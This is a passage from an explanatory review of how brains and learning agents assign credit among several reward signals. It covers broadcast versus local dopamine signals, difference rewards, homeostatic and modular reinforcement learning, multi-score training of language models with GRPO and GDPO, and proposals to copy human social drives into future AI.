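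Each network can learn better with its own baseline. The feeding network's baseline can depend on whether the companion network called, with a value of 1.5 after a call and 0.5 after silence. All four changes in the table then become 0.25, and the noise disappears. The reward is still broadcast, but the feeding network now needs information about what the companion network did.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) still starts from Williams's rule, with the value of the current situation as the baseline. This baseline makes the learning signal closely related to the reward prediction error.

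A baseline can remove only some of the noise. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) divides the variance of an agent's updates into parts due to the situation, the other agents' actions and the agent's own choice, and shows that a baseline can change only the last part. That is enough in the berry example because a call does not change what a berry is worth. If berries were valuable only in company, the right update for the feeding network would depend on whether the companion network had called, and no baseline could remove that variation.

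A more detailed baseline can even make the learning signal more variable. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a case in which some agents are learning and others are outside their control. The learners rarely choose one particular action, but it yields a high reward with the partners with whom they usually do badly. A baseline that accounts for the partners is therefore low when the reward for this action is high, so subtracting it increases the swings in the learning signal for that action.

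### Letting only the active network learn

With *gating*, a broadcast reward reaches every network, but only some of them learn from it. The feeding network might learn while the animal eats, and the companion network while the animal interacts with the group. Marblestone and colleagues point out that neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how neurons behave, can switch learning on and off in different brain areas at different times.

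A gate can also work inside a network, as in a family of models called attention-gated reinforcement learning. Feedback within the network helps determine which connections can change, and a reward signal sent to the whole network then drives the learning. According to Marblestone and colleagues, this seems more efficient than relying on random variation alone, though less efficient than backpropagation.

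Having networks take turns exploring does not by itself reduce the number of trials needed. If ten networks explore one at a time, each gets a reward signal unaffected by the others' exploration but learns on only a tenth of the trials. Marblestone and colleagues report a similar result for individual connections, where learning is about equally fast whether the connections are varied one at a time or all together. Gating saves time when the brain already has some information about which network caused the reward.

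It is hard to know which network caused an outcome. Suppose the animal is eating when the companion network makes a badly timed call, and the group drives the animal away from its food. If the gate is open only for the feeding network, that network learns to avoid a good feeding place, and the companion network learns nothing from its mistake. The finches' weaker dopamine response to the water light during song may be a partial gate of this kind.

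### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* is the total reward minus what the total would have been without one network's contribution. If R is the total and cᵢ is a default action that replaces what network i actually did, then:

Dᵢ = R(what all the networks did) − R(the same, but with cᵢ for network i)

In the toy model, the hungry animal's meal was worth 1 and its treatment by the group was worth −0.5, for a total of 0.5. Suppose each network does nothing by default. Without the feeding network's action, the total would be −0.5, so that network's difference reward is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Without the companion network's action, the total would be 1, so its difference reward is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The private wiring delivers the same signals.

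The two methods give different results when the networks' actions affect each other. Suppose the group still ignores the animal, but eating near the group is safer and adds 1 to the total.

| | Total reward | Feeding network | Companion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private signals, ignoring safety | – | 1 | −0.5 |
| Difference rewards, no safety benefit | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Difference rewards, with safety benefit | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

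With the private signal, the companion network learns to leave the group, which would make the animal worse off, whereas with the difference reward it learns to stay. The two difference rewards in the last row add up to 2.5, more than the total of 1.5, because both networks get credit for the safety they produced together. This double credit is correct because removing either action would lose the whole benefit.

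It is hard to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) note in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same moment and try another action. Choosing the default action can also be a problem. An alternative is to average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighting each by how likely the agent was to take it. In the berry example, this gives the feeding network a baseline that accounts for the companion network's choice.

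When the reward function is unknown, Castellini and colleagues train a separate network to predict the reward for any combination of actions. They report that their methods can significantly outperform others, particularly with more agents. When rewards are immediate, even a poor predictor need not push learning in the wrong direction on average, because its predictions affect only the baseline subtracted from the real reward.

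The proof that the method also works over longer periods has a gap. It treats the comparison at later steps as independent of the agent's earlier action, although that action may have determined where the agent ended up. Suppose an animal walks to a rich feeding place where it will receive 1 whatever it does next. Once there, the reward it gets and the average reward from its possible actions are both 1, so the difference is 0 and the walk gets no credit. Comparing total future rewards would credit the walk. Another method, COMA, does this, but it has to learn to predict future rewards for every combination of actions, which gets harder as the number of agents grows.

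Some networks can learn in a similar way without calculating the difference directly. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) shows that units trained with its gradient method optimise a difference-based objective. The gradient already estimates how a small change in a unit's output would affect the outcome, so the task need not be rerun without the unit.

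### Recent methods for large groups of agents

Yang and Liu argue that difference rewards and related methods still leave noise that grows with the number of agents. An exact difference reward leaves no such noise in the simplest case, where contributions just add up and arrive immediately. Their claim is more plausible when an agent has to estimate its contribution from a long and noisy sequence of shared rewards.

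One proposal is to add a second source of guidance to the broadcast reward. For many engineering systems, a mathematical model describes efficient operation, such as an even spread of work across servers. Each agent can learn from how its action moves the system towards or away from that state. If one server has too many tasks, the agents that send work there receive a strong signal, and agents that cannot affect it receive none.

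In tests on computer scheduling and power supply, the method converged within an average of 10 training episodes, with up to 1,500 agents. But the designer must supply a model whose recommended state is better than the current one, and must know how each agent affects the system. An animal may have something like this for regulating body temperature, but it has no such model for friendship.

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) instead starts with a separate reward for each agent and considers how one agent's choices affect another's reward. This allows a compromise between broadcast and private signals. An agent that can influence only three of a hundred local rewards can learn from the sum of those three alone. This sum is much less noisy than a full broadcast but, unlike a private reward, still reflects harm to the agent's neighbours. The agents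 need to know who affects whom, and a missing link would hide any harm done through it.

### Why the brain might broadcast anyway

Learning from a single number takes many trials, but Marblestone and colleagues observe that such signals are easy to compute and to deliver to other areas.

A broadcast also saves wiring. Suppose five kinds of reward matter to 20 networks. Connecting every source to every network takes 100 pathways, but connecting the five sources to one common centre, and the centre to the 20 networks, takes only 25. A newly evolved network could learn from food, warmth and company as soon as its cells responded to the common signal. A new kind of reward could train all the existing networks through a single new connection to the centre. If rejection lowered the common signal, an animal could learn to avoid it in the same way.

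This argument from economy shows why sharing might have evolved but doesn't establish that it did. It is also weaker if most rewards matter to only a few networks, because a private system would then need far fewer than 100 pathways.

A broadcast's other advantage is that it includes effects nobody anticipated. In the example of eating near the group, the private signal trained the companion network in the wrong direction every time, and more trials would only have reinforced the error. A broadcast of the total reward would be noisy but right on average, provided the total included safety. Private signals are therefore better when an animal must learn quickly and the networks' effects are separate, while a broadcast is better when the effects overlap and the animal has plenty of chances to learn.

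### The case for several signals

Marblestone and colleagues think the brain uses many training signals. They describe these in terms of *cost functions*, measures of error or failure that learning reduces. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting what comes into view next. The signals don't have to be rewards in the ordinary sense, and they can change as the brain develops. An area that recognises faces might first learn from a crude detector for two dots above a line, and later from signals about which expressions matter socially.

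Their main argument for separate signals is that animals must learn useful things from limited experience, and a signal suited to a brain area's task can guide it much more directly than a signal of the animal's overall success. It may also be easier for evolution to build in a signal that leads to the right solution than to build in the solution. Evolution can then adjust one signal without disturbing learning in other areas.

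Marblestone and colleagues cite research that found twenty types of dopamine neuron in fruit flies. These neurons connect to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre, where they train separate responses to smells. This shows that a brain can deliver many local teaching signals, but not that a mammal's cortex does. Several signals also need separate routes or chemicals, which Marblestone and colleagues consider plausible because the brain has hundreds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules.

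Local rewards could help even when all the circuits serve the same goal. When an animal reaches for fruit, one circuit chooses the target and another controls the muscles. If the fruit is rotten, a broadcast signal punishes the muscle circuit for a well-executed movement. A local signal based on the movement's accuracy and effort would avoid this. In finches, the song error signal that goes mainly to the song area seems to work similarly.

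A local reward can also produce the wrong behaviour. A muscle circuit rewarded only for saving effort would learn not to move, so its reward has to depend on whether the movement carried out the plan. A broadcast prediction error, by contrast, could punish the visual circuit for spotting a hawk, because the sighting is bad news for the animal. In the long run the broadcast should favour vigilance, because animals that notice hawks avoid worse outcomes, but an animal that misses one may not survive to learn from it. A local reward for detecting threats would give the visual circuit credit immediately. These examples are speculative, and it is uncertain which circuits in the mammalian brain would send and receive such rewards.

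Local rewards give circuits different standards of success, whereas the feature-specific dopamine errors can all include the same total reward. Local rewards also differ from separate rewards for needs such as food and company, because circuits with different local rewards, such as those for choosing, seeing and reaching, may all serve one need.

Marblestone and colleagues suggest that slow learning across the whole brain might coexist with stronger learning within each area. Fast local signals could drive most of the learning, while a weak broadcast signal gradually corrected circuits that succeeded by local measures but harmed the animal. They propose testing how far each signal reaches by disturbing activity in one small area and measuring how much learning follows.

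## Building an agent with a separate reward for each need

An agent that needs food and water can learn from one reward that combines both needs, or it can learn from a separate reward for each need and combine what it has learned when it acts. With a single reward, the agent may have to relearn a great deal when its needs change. Separate rewards avoid much of this relearning, but the agent then has to choose an action based on several values, and adding them up can make it expect rewards it can't get.

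### One reward for all needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an outcome does for the body. Each need has a *set point*, the ideal level of something such as blood sugar or body temperature. The *drive* D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

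Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁* is its set point. The exponents n and m control how much more a large deficit counts than a small one. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes.

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. An agent that is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of 16 + 1 = 17. Eating one unit of food lowers the drive to 9 + 1 = 10 and earns a reward of 7, while drinking one unit of water lowers it to 16 and earns 1. The next three units of food earn 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit would take the agent past its set point and earn −1, so the agent can learn to stop eating without a separate rule.

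These rewards work only if the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent would earn 16 whether it ate four units of food immediately or starved first and ate them later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the food is still worth 16 now but only 5.6 after ten steps. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any γ below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted deviation from the set points.

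The same reward can teach an agent to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent also learns to warm itself after the cue, because this keeps its temperature closer to normal over the next 24 hours than doing nothing would.

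An agent with a single reward has more trouble adapting when its needs change. If it learned while hungry that the feeding place is worth 7 and the water place 1, it will still go to the feeding place when it is full and thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making the body's condition part of the agent's state, so the feeding place can have one value for a hungry agent and another for a full one. But the agent then has many more values to learn. With 36 places and ten levels of each need, there are 3,600 combinations for two needs and 360,000 for four.

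A neural network can generalise from similar combinations, so it does not have to visit every one. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this approach to eating. Generalisation is less reliable for a need the agent has never had.

### A separate value for each need

*Reward Bases* proposes learning a value for each kind of reward and weighting these values only when the agent has to choose:

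V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

V₁ might be the food that the agent can expect from state s onwards, and V₂ the water. Each value has its own prediction error, which depends only on that value's reward. The weights m₁ and m₂ measure how much the agent currently needs food and water.

Suppose place A offers food worth 4 and place B offers water worth 3.

| | Weight on food | Weight on water | Value of A | Value of B |
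|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Thirsty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |

The agent goes to A when it is hungry and to B when it is thirsty, and it doesn't have to relearn anything because neither place has changed. If the weights never changed, the separate values would add up to what a single learner with the same behaviour would learn from the weighted total of the rewards.

An experiment with salt shows that rats can also revalue a reward immediately. The rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and the other an unpleasantly salty one. The researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although salt had never been rewarding for them. An agent that had stored only "this lever is bad" would have avoided it until it tasted the salt again. In *Reward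 Bases*, the agent has stored how much salt the lever predicts, so it can revalue the lever by changing the weight on salt.

This explanation assumes that the rat's brain already had a value for salt. An engineer would likewise have to list the agent's possible needs in advance. A more general method, the *successor representation*, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, so it can evaluate any reward that depends on the state. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three objects, the successor representation performed about as well as Reward Bases but stored 1,296 numbers (36 × 36) instead of 108 (36 × 3).

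Animals also seem to learn less about rewards they do not currently need. In one study, fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later preferred it to an equally palatable alternative, and the preference was much weaker in fish that first encountered it when full. To account for such findings, a second version of the model multiplies each prediction error by the current weight. A hungry agent with a weight of 0.2 on water would learn about water at a fifth of the normal speed. This version matches animal behavior better but makes the agent less flexible, because it may not have learned where to find water by the time it is thirsty.

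### How well the model fits dopamine data

If the brain keeps separate values, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. *Reward Bases* reanalyses cue responses from 19 neurons in one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. In seven of the neurons, the response depended significantly on the type of reward as well as its value; chance alone would produce about one such neuron. These preferences were similar in the first and second halves of the recordings.

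The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amounts of juice and banana. If every neuron carried the same prediction error, neurons that responded strongly to the cue for one should have responded strongly to the cue for the other. The correlation between the two responses was close to zero, and two neurons fired well below their usual rate after the banana cue. But the activity of all 19 neurons varied with the overall value of the reward. This looks more like a partly shared signal than a separate signal for each reward, though 19 neurons from one animal are a very small sample.

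An artificial agent could keep separate values for its needs without a separate channel for each error. In a simulated network, each dopamine neuron carried a random mixture of the food and drink errors and sent it to striatal cells through random connections. The network still learned the correct value of each cue, whether food or drink mattered at the time.

The model also fits recordings from rats that could press one lever for food and another for sugar. After the rats had eaten their fill of one reward, the lever for that reward triggered less dopamine release on the first trial, before they had received any more of it. A single stored value could not have changed without new experience. The size of the drop is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the model's weights to fit the data. An agent like Keramati and Gutkin's, which includes hunger in its state, might also show an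 immediate drop.

### One network or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether separate rewards help an agent learn. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It could see the nine squares around it and the levels of its four needs. At each step, the levels rose according to the resources on the new square, and every level fell by 0.004. All four levels started at 0.5 with a set point of 5, and the agent had one life of 30,000 steps to learn.

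One version of the agent used a single neural network that learned from a combined reward. The modular version had four smaller networks, each of which learned from a reward for one need. Every network learned *action values* (Q-values), which estimate the total reward the agent can expect after taking an action. The modular agent added up the four networks' values for each action and usually took the action with the highest sum.

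The single network did better when the agent first explored at random for a long time, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did about as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random exploration. It also reached its set points sooner, while the single network at first overshot them. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three needs stable, but the single network did not clearly recover.

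Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules make one another explore. When the need for food is strongest, the food network takes the agent to places the water network would not have chosen, and the water network learns about them too. Each network may also have less to learn, because it can ignore anything that doesn't affect its own need.

A larger study by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various environments. Modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased. The researchers attribute these advantages to the same two causes, exploration and more efficient representation. Training a single network on a modular agent's recorded experience could help separate the two. If the single network then learned as fast as the modular agent, exploration would be the main cause.

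### Was the single network a fair comparison?

The 2022 comparison favoured the single network in some respects. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor, 0.5, because it worked best for the single network.

However, the two agents did not learn from equivalent rewards. Both used Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2. For the modular agent, this gives the square of each deficit. For the single network, it raises every deficit to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root of the total, so small deficits count for very little beside large ones. The table applies both versions to the agent that is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water.

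| | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.98 | 0.03 |
| Modular agent, adding its rewards | 7 | 1 |

The single network earned almost no reward for correcting a small deficit while it had a large one. But the researchers scored both agents on their deviations from the set points, counting a unit of food and a unit of water equally. The drive is lowest in both versions when every need is at its set point, and the single network did learn to reach a range of set points. The difference in rewards may still have slowed it down.

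The difference matters more in the test that fixed one need at 20, which is 15 above its set point. If that need stayed in the single network's reward formula, as the published equation implies, it would have greatly reduced the reward for correcting the others. With the remaining needs at their set points, correcting a deficit of 1 would normally earn a reward of 1. With one need fixed at 20, it would earn √(15⁴ + 1) − 15² ≈ 0.002, while the modular agent would still earn 1. The single network's failure to recover may therefore come largely from the reward formula.

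The modular agent also received four separate rewards at every step, while the single network received only one. A single network with four sets of outputs, one for each need, could have learned from the same four rewards. The 2022 study did not include such a network, so it cannot show whether the advantage came from separate networks or only from separate rewards. Another simple check would be to run the single network on the sum of the squared deficits.

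### When adding values goes wrong

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) introduce the method of adding up action values and argue that it works better than letting each module recommend an action. Suppose the food module values going left at 5 and going right at 4, while the water module values left at 1 and right at 9. Counting recommendations gives a tie, but adding the values favours going right by 13 to 6.

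Whether the sum is reliable depends on how the modules learn. Suppose an agent can eat a juicy fruit now, worth 6 as food and 6 as water, or wait. If it waits, it reaches a fork where it can take only one of two paths, one leading to food worth 10 and the other to water worth 10. The table ignores discounting.

| | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fruit | 6 | 6 | 12 |
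| Wait, as Q-learning values it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then take the water | 0 | 10 | 10 |

*Q-learning*, the standard method that Dulberg and colleagues' networks also use, estimates an action's value as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. When each module uses it separately, the food module calculates the value of waiting as if the agent will then turn towards the food, and the water module as if it will turn towards the water. The agent therefore values waiting at 20 and rejects the fruit, although waiting can bring only 10. More experience does not correct the error, because each module correctly estimates what it could get if it controlled the agent alone.

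In mathematical terms, module i moves its value for the current action towards

rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The sum of the modules' separate maximums can be larger than the maximum of their sum, because different modules may choose different actions.

Russell and Zimdars solve this with *Sarsa*, an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns the value of what the agent actually does. Each module replaces the maximum with Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Suppose the agent always takes the water at the fork and the learning rate is 0.5. The food module's value for waiting falls from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, while the water module's stays at 10. After three visits the sum is 11.25, below 12, so the agent starts choosing the fruit.

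The correction works because all the modules now evaluate the same behaviour, so their values add up to the value of the total reward. Russell and Zimdars show that the whole agent can then reach the best overall policy. But it must explore less over time, or its values will include the results of its random actions.

Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent did well even though it added up separate Q-learning values. Its discount factor of 0.5 may have helped by giving later rewards little weight. In the fork example, it would cut the exaggerated value of waiting from 20 to 10, and the agent would correctly eat the fruit. An agent that has to plan further ahead would be less protected from this exaggeration.

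### When priorities change

On-policy learning causes a different problem when the agent's needs change. Suppose the agent has been thirsty for a long time, with a weight of 0.2 on food and 1 on water. It has always waited and then taken the water, so its food module has learned that waiting brings no food. When the agent becomes hungry, waiting is the best choice because it can then take the food at the fork, but the food module still predicts that waiting will bring none.

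| Weights on food and water | Eat the fruit | Wait: true value | Wait: separate Q-learning | Wait: on-policy, after long thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1) | 12 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Hungry (1, 0.2) | 7.2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Separate Q-learning chooses wrongly when the weights are equal, and on-policy learning chooses wrongly when the agent has just become hungry. The second problem also limits the instant revaluation in Reward Bases, which learns on-policy. The agent can immediately revalue places A and B because what they offer is fixed. But if what it gets depends on a later choice, its stored values may reflect the choices it made under its old needs.

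In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) found this interference in simulations where the more important of two juices kept changing. While the agent pursued one juice, its values for the other became less accurate. They also note that these learning rules give identical predictions when a single step leads to the reward. Many dopamine experiments have only one step, so they can't show which rule the brain uses.

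### Other ways to combine values

Engineers had already used separate rewards to achieve above-human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave each source of reward its own value function. Each function usually depends on only part of the game, so it is easier to learn than one function for the total. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that rewards in this game differ in size by three orders of magnitude, and separate functions may also help with that.

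Later papers describe the architecture's learning rule in two ways. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives a version in which each module's value is calculated as if the agent will next take the action best for that module, which has the same fault as separate Q-learning. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* describes "mean bootstrapping", in which each module uses the average value of the possible next actions. Averaging avoids the overestimate, but it can underestimate how much reward an agent that chooses well will get. With two paths at the fork, each module's estimate would be 5, and the sum would be the correct 10. If the fork also had eight empty paths, each estimate would be only 1, and the agent would value waiting at 2 instead of 10.

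*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* also describes a method called RD², in which every value function uses the next action that is best for the sum. At the fork, this gives the correct total of 10, and the agent can learn the best action's value without taking it. However, the food and water values still depend on which action was best under the current weights. If the agent has been thirsty throughout training, its food value for waiting will be 0, as with on-policy learning.

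Mahajan and Seymour propose *soft Q-learning*, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version:

V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

E is the average over actions chosen according to a default policy, such as choosing at random. The temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions, and the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the default. Each need has its own soft values, which the agent combines across needs with a similar smooth maximum. Mahajan and Seymour show that the combined values are exactly right if the agent combines the separate rewards into a total in the same way.

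That total is a smooth maximum, not the sum of food and water. In the fork example with τ = 1, equal weights and a random default policy, waiting has a combined value of 9.3 and the fruit has a value of 6, so the agent waits even though the fruit provides more food and water in total. A smooth maximum favours satisfying one need very well, which may suit an agent that acts on only one need at a time but not one that has to balance all its needs. Mahajan and Seymour also tried adding the rewards within the same framework, and this too did better than adding ordinary Q-learning values.

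One preprint compared several methods in a simulated four-room building where the agent's goal changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning collected the most reward. When an old goal became important again, the successor representation took far longer than the other methods to find it, because its stored predictions depended on the agent's recent behaviour. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its agent pursued only one goal at a time, which is the situation best suited to a smooth maximum.

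Separate values may also help an agent deal with danger, because it can set a fear aside without unlearning it. Mice repeatedly approach an unfamiliar object and retreat from it, and dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rises when they retreat but not when they approach. In a simulation with one built-in fear of the object, the threat signal appeared during both approach and retreat. Mahajan and Seymour reproduced the retreat-only signal by giving the agent two values, one for a dangerous object and one for a harmless object, and weighting them by how likely danger seemed. Other ways of switching between the two values gave similar results, so the data do not establish how the brain sets the weights.

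### Is a single reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that maximising a reward could account for intelligence and related abilities in animals and machines. This reward was a *scalar*, a single number, which can include several goals by giving each a weight. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replied that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence. It argued for keeping several rewards separate, partly because an agent that maximises one number may behave unsafely.

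One common argument against scalar rewards applies only to those that give each need a fixed weight. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of food and 10 units short of water, and can choose one of three plans.

| Plan | Food | Water | Sum | Fall in squared deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only food | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Only water | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 | 8 | 128 |

An agent that needs both food and water to survive should choose some of each. With any fixed, positive weights on food and water, one of the extreme plans scores higher than this balanced plan. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is also a single number, but it favours the balanced plan. Reward Bases keeps separate values but can still fail to choose the balanced plan, because it applies the agent's current weights to all ten units of food, even though the agent would be less hungry after the first few.

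A scalar reward can therefore describe many goals that involve several needs, but it is harder to defend as the only information an agent learns from. A total of 10 could have come from food, water or both, and an agent that stores only the total cannot work out later how much came from water. Silver and colleagues could reply that a capable agent would learn to track food and water separately because doing so earns more reward. That is possible, but the agent would need enough experience of changing needs to learn this distinction, which separate rewards provide from the start.

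The later work mostly supports this division between learning and choosing. Mahajan and Seymour accept that an agent eventually needs a single number to guide its choice, but they doubt that the brain learns from a single prediction error. The modular agents also add their values together before acting, so their success shows only that it can help to combine the rewards later.

Separate rewards do not make an agent safe by themselves. If the agent simply adds its values, it will accept a danger valued at −50 to get food valued at 60, because the total is 10. An engineer who wants a firm limit could have the agent reject any action whose danger value is below −20, then add up the values for each remaining action. This rule needs a separate danger value because a risky meal and a small, safe one could both total 10.

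## Deciding what to copy into artificial agents

Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots, often want a model to be both accurate and brief. They usually score its answers on each goal and add up the scores before the model learns from them. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that adding the scores together loses useful information. Neuroscience offers other designs, such as a separate signal for danger, but researchers have tried these mainly in small simulations. Proposals to copy human social drives are still at the planning stage.

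### How language models learn from several scores

In one common kind of training, a language model answers each question several times and a program scores every answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual way of combining the scores. Developers add them up and apply a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's total with the totals of the model's other answers to the same question:

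advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the totals vary. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage uses the group average as its baseline, and it is a broadcast signal because every word in the answer gets the same advantage, including words that did not affect the result.

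Suppose a model gives two answers, and the program tests each for correctness and format. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so the model gets no more credit for passing two tests than for passing one.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each score within the group before adding the scores up. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. Finally, GDPO rescales the results across many questions so the advantages do not grow as developers add more scores.

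GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two answers pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. They say that GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero and that GDPO would not. But the answers' standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first test and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each answer's two scores add up to zero unless the developer gives the tests different weights.

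GDPO still updates the whole network with one number, but how much each score counts now depends on how rare success is. The table shows this effect for 16 answers scored on correctness and length, before the final rescaling. In both groups, the only correct answer of interest exceeds the length limit.

| Group of 16 answers | Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 8 short enough | Correct but too long | 0.85 | 2.78 |
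| 1 correct, 8 short enough | Wrong but short | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 8 correct, 15 short enough | Correct but too long | −0.85 | −2.78 |
| 8 correct, 15 short enough | Wrong but short | −0.85 | −0.72 |

GRPO scores the two answers equally because each passes one test. GDPO strongly favours the correct answer when correct answers are rare. When long answers are rare, it penalises a correct long answer almost four times as heavily as a wrong short one. Standardising therefore gives the goals relative weights that the developer did not choose and that change from question to question.

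Leaving the scores as they are also implicitly sets how much each one counts against the others. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music to computer programs, points out that a score that varies a lot can dominate the total even when the developer has given the other scores substantial weight.

### What separate standardising achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics, with one score for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives the results on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

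| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals with every model, but all three models were more accurate on AIME before this training. The training made their answers shorter, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. Over five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie, although Liu and colleagues write that their method wins "across all settings".

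They also trained models to call outside software in a fixed format. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it does distinguish a total of 2 from a total of 1. Training with that version produced 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers, so preserving the size of the difference is evidently not enough by itself.

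Other researchers have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes using it to train a model that searches for information before it answers. Liu and colleagues experimented only on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in the much larger models that leading companies sell.

### Making one score depend on another

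Developers who care more about accuracy than brevity can give length a smaller weight, but the reduction may have to be large. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model less strict about the length limit. At the higher weights, the model kept meeting the limit because doing so was much easier than passing the correctness test.

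A different rule, which gave the model the reward for length only if its answer was also correct, worked better. A short wrong answer therefore received no reward. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training. 12.3% of answers were too long. With GRPO, the same rule gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers.

For this model, making one goal conditional on the other raised AIME accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO had. An engineer who copies only the brain's separate channels could miss this gain. The finches' weaker dopamine response to water during courtship is a loose parallel, but the engineers did not need it to find their rule.

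### Copying human social drives

Even with better arithmetic, designers still have to decide which scores an agent should have. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests looking for them in the brain, where he distinguishes two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, builds up a person's concepts from experience. The *steering subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger. His proposal concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns much as the brain does. Its programmers would write the steering subsystem, so they could include the drives that make people care about one another and leave out the rest.

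Byrnes thinks these drives are at least partly modular. He would be surprised if the circuit behind jealousy and pleasure at other people's misfortunes overlapped much with the circuit behind compassion for friends. If the circuits are separate, programmers might set jealousy to zero and raise compassion above the human level.

Neural reuse makes this kind of editing risky, because removing a circuit to eliminate one function also disrupts any others it serves. Byrnes raises the possibility that a sense of fairness develops from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AI without jealousy might not care about fairness. Separate modifiability would be the right test here too, but researchers can't apply it until they find the circuits involved.

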